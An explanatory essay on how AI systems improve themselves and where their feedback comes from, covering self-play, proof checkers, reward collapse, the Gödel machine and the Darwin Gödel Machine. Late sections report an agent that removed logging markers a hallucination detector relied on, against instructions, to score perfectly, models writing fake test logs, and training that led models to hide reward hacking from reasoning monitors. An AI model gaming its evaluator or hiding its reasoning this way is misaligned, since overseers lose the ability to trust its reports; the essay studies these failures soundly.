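The output of a Python program mostly follows logically from the program, but it can also reveal facts about the language. For example, Python rounds −7 ÷ 2 down to −4 in whole-number division, while many other languages round it to −3. Python's designers could have chosen differently, so the result is new information to a model that doesn't know the convention.

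Training on these exercises raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although Python never checked answers to those tests. Either the reasoning practice carried over or the training brought out mathematical ability the model already had. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage, since the model had already trained on large amounts of human writing and code. Results also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points overall, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems people had chosen.

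Python can check whether an answer is right, but not whether the exercise was worth doing. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to fill this gap by rewarding exercises that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a fixed set of outside problems would. The outside problems come with correct solutions, so this reward brings in information about which skills people want.

*SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks based on documents, where no program can mark the answers. A frozen copy of the original model judges both tasks and answers. The learner can't alter this copy, but both may make the same mistakes. Without the judge's quality checks, the task-writer drifted towards generic tasks that had nothing to do with the documents but still earned rewards.

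### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. Human reviewers may overlook a gap because the writing is confident or the author is famous, but a checker such as Lean applies the same rules to every proof. Unless it exploits a bug in the checker, a model can get a proof accepted only by making every step valid.

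Suppose a model writes a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades, and Lean accepts it. As with the product of two numbers, the answer was already fixed, so the verdict adds no Shannon information. But it lets mathematicians learn an important fact without spending weeks checking the proof.

The models found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. This suggests that Lean confirmed a finished argument and did not guide the search for it. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, where an internal model found a counterexample that settles a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks.

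When people use a proof checker only as a final check on which results to trust, the model stays unchanged. If the developer also trains the model on only the proofs that pass, the checker helps to improve the model by filtering its training data.

Lean also can't determine whether a formal statement means what people intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalized it without requiring the two numbers to be prime, the statement would be trivial, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Detecting this mistake takes information about what people meant, which the axioms don't contain.

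### Where does the system end?

Whether these signals are external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Ross Ashby, who later proved the good regulator theorem with Conant, considered this problem in a 1952 paper, *Can a mechanical chess-player outplay its designer?* He argued that a machine could outplay its designer if it generated random variations and kept those that played better. The designer would need to know how to recognise a win, but not the best moves.

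Ten years later, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that no machine can organise itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page about Ashby's work, explains that "organization" here means the rule by which a system changes. Suppose a machine seems to replace its rule f with a better rule g. If its own state caused the change, then a larger rule already specified when to use each, and that larger rule has not changed. Otherwise, something outside the machine must have caused the change.

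For example, an air conditioner may heat a room when it is below 18 degrees and cool it when it is above 25. It follows this one rule all day, even though its behaviour seems to change as the day gets hotter.

*More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine S can appear self-organising only by "being coupled to another machine". S can then organise itself within the larger system formed by the two machines, S + x. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *SELF-ORGANIZING SYSTEM*, the biophysicist Heinz von Foerster similarly argued that organisms organise themselves only together with their environments.

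Ashby's homeostat was an electrical machine that rewired itself until it became stable. Goldstein's *Principles of the self-organizing system*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper, attributes its changes to an upper level that rearranged the lower level at random. The homeostat therefore reorganised itself only if both levels are counted as part of it.

In AlphaZero's case, S could be the network's weights and x the search program and rules. AlphaZero then receives external feedback in every game. If the boundary is instead drawn around the whole computer, AlphaZero receives no external feedback after training starts, yet it still becomes far better at chess. If the system also includes the people at DeepMind, even the choice of game and training settings came from inside it.

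Ashby's argument does not limit how good a machine can become. The whole AlphaZero program followed one fixed procedure throughout training, so by Ashby's definition it never organised itself. But it changed its own weights in ways that raised its performance, which is self-improvement as defined at the start.

### Autonomy and closure

Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems, which work without people, from epistemically closed ones, which have no independent check on their own beliefs. A loop is closed to the extent that its training targets, judgements and evidence come from the same family of models.

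A system can be autonomous without being closed, and vice versa. AlphaZero plays without human help, but the rules can still show that it misjudged a position, so it is autonomous but not closed. If a manager at a company approves every update to a model by looking only at the model's own confidence scores, the process is almost completely closed, but it isn't autonomous because it needs the manager.

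Zenil and colleagues therefore deny that self-play, theorem proving and program optimisation are counterexamples to their argument. In each case, the share of human-written material can approach zero, but something independent of the model still determines success.

This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. In the popular version of the argument, an AI system needs a continuing supply of information from outside. Zenil and colleagues require only a standard that the model's current beliefs do not determine, and a sealed computer can contain such a standard. Their version must also allow for the temporary gains from sharpening.

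They consider open-ended science harder than games or proofs because the right test is often unknown in advance. A researcher studying an unfamiliar physical process may have to decide what to measure and build the instrument to measure it. A fixed set of rules can't supply the result of such an experiment.

### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, rank feedback signals by how reliable they are.

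| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies to few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Program tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models that mark answers | Limited by the judge's own ability |
| Intrinsic signal | Confidence, agreement among answers | Easiest to game |

They observe that self-improvement is generally stronger with signals higher in the table. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and scores them by running them, has found faster routines for multiplying matrices, a calculation AI systems use constantly.

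Chen and colleagues describe this as "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. They also suggest that researchers may prefer subjects with easy, automatic checks because experiments there are faster and easier to publish. If so, part of the pattern may reflect which systems people build and how easily they can measure success. In the census by Tan and colleagues, for instance, the 14 systems without a machine-checkable target relied on rewards from an environment or on practical outcomes, which have no answer key.

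The survey also cites an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, but adding one verification step in the third round raised it again. This supports the ranking only weakly, because new content isn't necessarily better.

The hierarchy ranks ways of checking progress towards a goal someone has already chosen. It doesn't assess whether the goal is worthwhile, so a system with a perfect proof checker could still prove theorems that nobody needs.

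### When correct feedback does not prevent collapse

Even with a good verifier, training can destroy the ability it was meant to improve. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming. A program ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. In one run, the share of solutions that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

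In Lin's run, the model's reward fell along with its accuracy, whereas in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found with majority votes, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The feedback in Lin's run reflected the failure, but the training procedure did not correct it. A heating system can have the same fault if its thermometer is accurate but its controller responds badly.

Lin thinks training first strengthened useful abilities and then narrowed the model's behaviour around patterns that had earned rewards. The verdicts may also have become less informative. If every solution fails, the verdict is completely predictable and carries zero bits, so the model can't learn from it which solution was closer to working. A model restarted from step 50 and trained for another 20 steps passed 81% of the time, while one restarted from step 150 never passed.

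The 200-step curve comes from a single run, but the pattern also appeared in repeated experiments with shorter training periods. In these, Lin trained models for ten periods of 20 steps each and compared several ways to limit the damage. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate at the end.

| Method | Final pass rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 11.8% | 5 |
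| REINFORCE, with each period stopped soon after the previous period's best step | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO, which compares solutions within a group | 20.7% | 5 |

GRPO preserved more of the gains from one period to the next, but within each period the pass rate still fell about 17 points from its peak, as it did with REINFORCE. In a separate test, penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour did not prevent collapse either.

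These results show that accurate feedback isn't enough by itself. Its value also depends on how the system responds to it and when training stops. The collapse may not occur in all training with program tests, since the models were small and REINFORCE in this basic form is often unstable.

### Which tasks enter training

The choice of exercises can matter more than the reward for solving them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base in a setup similar to Absolute Zero. The model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. A filter, called a gate, admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice.

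In some runs, the rewards used the true output from Python. In others, the solver's reward depended on how many of its 16 answers agreed, and the exercise-writer's reward used the output it had claimed for its own program. Pu and colleagues also repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

| Rewards based on | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
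|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True outputs | On | 71% | 61% |
| The model's own answers | On | 67% | 60% |
| True outputs | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| The model's own answers | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the model learned almost as much from its own answers as from the true ones. Python filtered out questions without a stable answer, and agreement among the model's answers to the remaining questions was then a useful guide. The model still received external feedback, but only on the questions.

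Without the gate, the two kinds of reward failed for different reasons. Even the reward based on what Python printed became uninformative, because some programs give different outputs each time they run, for example by printing an unordered set, and no solver can reliably predict those outputs. The reward for agreement led the solver to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps it was earning almost the maximum reward with almost no correct answers.

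Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was sufficient without the gate. This is true of their Python experiments but too strong for the simple language, where rewards based on true outputs kept accuracy close to its starting level. They explain that the language served the same purpose as the gate, because none of its programs had an ambiguous output. Even there, however, the model did not clearly improve without the gate.

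With the gate off and agreement as the solver's reward, the model collapsed faster when the exercise-writer had better information, in the form of a reward that used true outputs. Pu and colleagues think that this reward favoured clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver could more easily learn to give answers that agreed with each other.

They then let a fixed share of the invalid programs through the gate while the model learned from its own answers. Python accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but fell to 0.4% when 40% were. At the 40% setting, a broader score that included other programming tasks stayed slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only that score could have missed the collapse.

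The strict gate kept training stable, but the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the exercises it proposed were suitable for further practice, and it had already learned what it could from the stored ones. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding exercises from outside.

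## How much outside feedback is enough?

How much outside feedback a model needs depends mainly on what it lacks. A few bits can be enough to bring out an ability it already has, and some models improve greatly after training on a single problem. Learning new facts about the world takes at least as many bits as the facts contain.

### Bits per verdict

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit, and less if the result is predictable. Telling the model the right answer can provide far more, because it supplies −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer.

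| Chance of success | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 7.6 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes. In mathematics, the verdicts carry no Shannon information, but a similar limit applies to the number of possible results. With the same starting weights, problems and random numbers, 10,000 verdicts can lead to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different trained models.

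Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the data-processing inequality to derive a limit on how much information the reward can supply in policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Each attempt changes the weights by a direction multiplied by a number. The model's own output determines the direction, and only the number depends on the reward, so the reward supplies roughly 1 bit per attempt. By this count, the reward supplied at most 320,000 bits in a training run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, and at most 5.3 million bits in the 5.3 million attempts that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

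Ordinary text supplies far more information than verdicts do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of its first stage of training. At that rate, all the verdicts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried no more bits than about a dozen novels.

### Training on a single problem

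Gains don't seem to depend only on the number of bits, since training on a single problem can produce large ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt one geometry problem 1,024 times per training step. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set.

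A problem about wind pressure on a sail worked about as well. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Every verdict in that run depends only on this number and the model's answers. The untrained model already answered 12.8 in 6.3% of attempts, so learning that it was the expected answer supplied only about 4 bits.

The wording of the problem supplied more information, and so did the choice of problem, which can contribute up to 10 bits when there are 1,209 to choose from. But the choice usually mattered little. Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried individually, 12 each raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The model almost never gave the expected answer to the other two.

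They also changed the expected answer to the sail problem:

| Expected answer | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8 (answer key) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929,725 (absurd) | 64.4% |
| None: no rewards at all | 65.4% |

In the last row, training mainly encouraged the model to vary its output, and this alone produced three quarters of the gain.

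Much of the improvement came from fixing the answers' format. Before training, the model responded to one equation by repeating a stray word and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues think format also explains much of the gain from the full set of problems, though the sail problem brought some improvement beyond formatting.

Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and only to 19.8% with the full set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long examples of reasoning, gained 6.9 points from one problem and considerably more from the full set.

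### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues tested rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

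Other researchers found the same difference between model families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding incorrect answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B, while the performance of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low.

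One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Shao and colleagues instead suspect that the gains come from clipping, a rule that limits how far one training step can change the probability of a token. They think clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which for Qwen include reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also warns that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, which can change their scores before training.

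Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that contamination is not the whole explanation. They generated new arithmetic problems and trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. They also prove that rewards assigned by independent coin tosses carry no information about which answers are correct.

Early in the model's training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of the first stage, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards raised it to an average of only 6.8%. After the model was trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% to an average of 40.3%.

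The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Mao and colleagues tested twelve versions from this later stage. Random rewards added more than 10 points on average to only three of them, and in the worst case reduced accuracy by 11.8 points.

The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contains no answers, but it specifies which of the model's abilities to practise.

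### Thirteen parameters

Another way to limit what a model learns is to limit how much of it can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, do this with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces the weights W in a layer of the network with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of the original weights, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

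Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

The 15-point gain may overstate what the model learned. Elsewhere, the same paper cites an earlier study in which the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, so the test setup probably accounts for part of the gain. On six mathematics tests, training only 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the earlier study.

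Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

They also suggest why verdicts can work better than worked solutions here. The model has to learn all the bits in a worked solution, though most concern wording that doesn't affect the answer, while a verdict concerns only success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument but adds that reinforcement learning works only when the model is already within a few bits of the desired behaviour, so it could not teach a model a language from scratch. Similarly, the feedback required by the data-rate theorem depends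 on the errors that grow, not on the size of the plant.

A 26-byte update is too small to store the answers to thousands of problems, so if it works on the training problems, it will probably work on similar new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems.

### Feedback friction

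A model can also receive plenty of information and fail to use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models nearly ideal feedback on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the right answer and, for some sets, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The model being tested had up to ten tries and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

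Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a few of them can change the result substantially.

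Detailed feedback helped. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But even simple verdicts sometimes contained enough information to find the answer. On a question with four options, three "wrong" verdicts leave only one possibility, yet models often repeated one or two options already marked wrong.

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the remaining errors of two versions of Claude 3.7 on four of the question sets. For each version and question set, o4-mini attributed most of the errors (63% to 100%) to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the others to faults in the feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

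Excluding answers that a model had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and how familiar the subject was, and different models got stuck on different questions. Their experiment did not change the models' weights, so it shows how well models use feedback while answering, which may differ from how well they learn from it in training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

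### Selecting an ability or learning a fact

Suppose a model has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem and one of them is much better than the rest. Ten bits are enough to identify it. That could explain why training a model on one problem, or training just 13 of its parameters, can greatly improve its performance in mathematics.

Suppose the model has to learn 1,000 door codes, each with four random digits. One code contains 13.3 bits, so all of them contain about 13,300, and 10,000 verdicts would not be enough even if each carried a full bit. In practice the model would need far more, because a guess is right only once in 10,000 times and most verdicts would be a predictable "wrong" that tells it little. Finding each code would take about 5,000 guesses on average, or five million in all, whereas a list of the codes is only 4,000 digits long.

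A small test in a personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, fits this reasoning. Learning 100 items from one-bit rewards took about ten times as long as learning them from the correct labels.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of learning by giving a model the same number of verdicts on door codes and on mathematics. It should also include random verdicts, because any gain they produce cannot come from information about which answers are right. TinyLoRA would make the contrast especially clear, because a 208-bit update can store at most 15 complete door codes, however long training lasts. If an update of that size greatly improves the model's mathematics, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

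### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

That experiment would distinguish old abilities from new facts, but a model might also develop a new ability without learning any new facts, as AlphaZero did in chess. Researchers disagree about whether the usual training of language models also produces new abilities in this way.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly does not teach models to solve new problems. They compared models before and after training by counting how many problems each could solve at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. This suggests that training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

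The comparison is weaker when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Some of the original models' successes may therefore have been luck. Lucky guesses would be much less likely on problems that require a complete proof or a working program.

Critics also argue that a very small chance of success is not an ability in any practical sense. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each step reliable would let the model do a task that, in practice, no user could have relied on it to do before. Others reply that this kind of gain is still limited, because training can only make a step reliable if the model could already do it sometimes.

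Both sides could be right about this example. Picking out a one-in-a-million response takes only 20 bits, so the change is a small selection in terms of information, but it makes a great practical difference. Finding that response by trial and error is much harder because almost every verdict would be "wrong", as with the door codes. Training on shorter tasks first would avoid much of this difficulty.

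A stricter test would use long tasks with answers almost impossible to guess. Researchers would give the original model millions of attempts at the whole task and at each step, then check whether the trained model can perform steps the original never got right. A low starting score alone would not show that an ability is new. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, and the best from the other reached 55%.

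## What keeps a system on course when it can change its own evaluator?

A system that can change its own evaluator stays on course only if each change is judged by a standard that the change can't affect. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, uses its current goal to evaluate any proposal to replace that goal. More recent systems rely on tests, people or measurements outside the code they can rewrite. If a system's changes also affect those checks, the measured error can stay at zero while the true error grows.

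### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, how the environment may behave and which events earn rewards. They also define the machine's utility u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

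1. The task program runs as usual, and the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The searcher generates possible rewrites, together with proofs about them.
3. A checker looks for a proof that u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).
4. If it finds one in time, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has a million seconds left and earns a point for each ten-second task. A rewrite that takes 1,000 seconds to install and halves the time per task would raise its total from 100,000 points to 199,800. The machine doesn't have to prove these exact figures, only that installing the rewrite now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof must also rule out a better result from waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, assuming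 the axioms are consistent.

The machine gets its feedback mostly from deduction, but it can also use data from outside. One instruction turns the current contents of its memory, including sensor inputs, into a theorem, so a robot could run an experiment and use the result in later proofs.

The same rule protects the machine's goal, because the machine can adopt a new utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Suppose a chess machine could change its utility function to count every game as a win. It would get a perfect score under the new function, but the change wouldn't help it win games under the old one, so it could not prove the change useful.

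### What the proofs depend on

If a machine's axioms are false, it can validly prove that a harmful rewrite would help. Suppose one axiom is that a motor never jams, and the machine then observes a jam. Its theorems now contradict each other, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that a disastrous rewrite would help. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions.

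Accurate axioms can also describe the wrong goal. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeating a single pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. This would be a success by the machine's utility function, even if its designers had wanted something else.

The machine may also fail to find useful proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites. A more practical problem is that it can't use a rewrite whose proof takes too long to find. It may be easy to prove that a faster subroutine is worth installing, but much harder to prove that a new search tool will help a language model write software, because that depends on how the model responds to the tool.

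The machine also has trouble proving that its own reasoning is sound. Suppose it can install a successor that will make further changes whenever it proves them useful. To accept those future proofs in advance, the machine needs the principle that whatever its axioms prove is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system with ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The machine might prove the soundness of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

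Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite automatically accounts for all the later changes the rewrite makes possible, but this doesn't show that the machine can find such proofs.

An earlier method of Schmidhuber's used measurement instead of proof. It periodically checked whether rewards had come in faster since each self-modification, and undid the changes after which they had not. This does not guarantee that the surviving changes are the best ones.

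### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces proof with testing. The system it describes is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent rewrites this program, while the model's weights stay fixed.

In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit software.

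| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (changes to existing software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the changes to later agents in a comparison run, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. Progress was also worse without the archive, because one bad change made the next improvement harder. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

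The gains carried over to tests not used in the search and to a different underlying model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

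The agents could not change the benchmarks or the rule for choosing parents, but in a separate experiment on hallucination, they could edit something the evaluation depended on. The underlying model sometimes wrote a fake log of a software test it had never run, and later steps treated the log as evidence that the code worked. The researchers tried to evolve agents that did this less often, using a detector that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score without changing the detector. It removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector no longer received the evidence it needed.

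Related systems change the search or give the agent control over more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which keeps a similar archive but guides the search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure used to modify the agent. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

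### Does self-modification require a self-description?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, in their paper on self-referential introspection, ask what a system needs in order to direct its own changes. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. In his design, a self-copying machine carries a description of itself, which it both follows and copies.

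They conjecture that recursive self-modification has a similar "introspection threshold". Above it, a program can simulate its own code, evaluate the result and write a modified version:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Here e is the program's code, f_T simulates it for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M writes the new code e′.

Their supporting theorem concerns a finite system that receives none of its own code from outside, computes every change itself, and can write anything in any part of its code while leaving the rest unchanged. To produce an unchanged successor, such a system must write out its entire code, so it needs a complete description of itself. A finite program can't contain a full literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so the system must store a description of its working parts and a mechanism that expands that description into the full code.

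The conjecture goes well beyond the theorem, which covers only systems that receive none of their code from outside and can rewrite every part of themselves. On an ordinary computer, a program can open the file that contains its own code, so it doesn't need to store a separate description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would count this as outside help. A system can also improve a great deal without being able to rewrite every part of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its model's weights, and AlphaZero learned chess without any description of its own code.

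The paper's distinction between selecting a change and writing it is useful beyond the paper itself. An outside reward can help a system choose between two versions of itself, but it doesn't give the system access to its own code, and that access alone doesn't show which version is better. For example, someone with the source code of a trading program can change any line, but may need market results to learn which changes make money.

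Zhang, Yuan and Zhang support the second half of this claim with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour meets a given standard. A system can test a new version for a fixed number of steps, but the test may not show how that version will behave afterwards.

They also prove that no safety rule inside such a system's code is permanently secure, because some sequence of changes would rewrite it. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it doesn't show that a more selective system would ever make those changes. A Gödel machine, for instance, could delete a safety rule only after proving that doing so served its current goal. But a guarantee that doesn't depend on the system's judgement has to come from outside the code it can rewrite. They argue that human oversight should provide this guarantee.

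### When the evaluator drifts with the system

In control terms, an evaluator contains a sensor and a set point. The agent that removed the log markers disabled the sensor. The set point can also move without anyone intending it.

Suppose users want 200-word answers, but each round of training makes a model's answers 10 words longer as a side effect. After each round, a judge compares the answers with its own target length, which starts at 200 words, and the developer shortens them until they match it. If the target stays at 200, each correction removes all 10 extra words.

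Now suppose the developer first updates the judge on the model's latest answers, which moves its preferred length halfway towards theirs. In the first round, the answers grow to 210 words and the preferred length moves to 205. The correction then shortens the answers to 205 words, so the measured error is zero even though they are 5 words too long. The same thing happens in every round.

The last column of the table adds user ratings, which move the judge's preference a tenth of the way back to 200 each round.

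| Round | Error reported after correction | True error with a fixed judge | True error if the judge follows the model | True error if users' ratings also correct the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 words | 5 words |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 words | 33 words |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 words | 44 words |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | Grows without limit | 50 words |

The judge's final reading is the same in every case, so the true error can't be determined from it. Updating the judge more cautiously slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If its preference moved only a tenth of the way towards the latest answers, the true error would still reach 20 words after 20 rounds.

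The users' ratings bound the error but don't remove it. The internal model principle suggests that removing a steady drift completely would take something like an integrator acting on the errors users report.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A monitor can also become misleading when training changes the evidence it relies on. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

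| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

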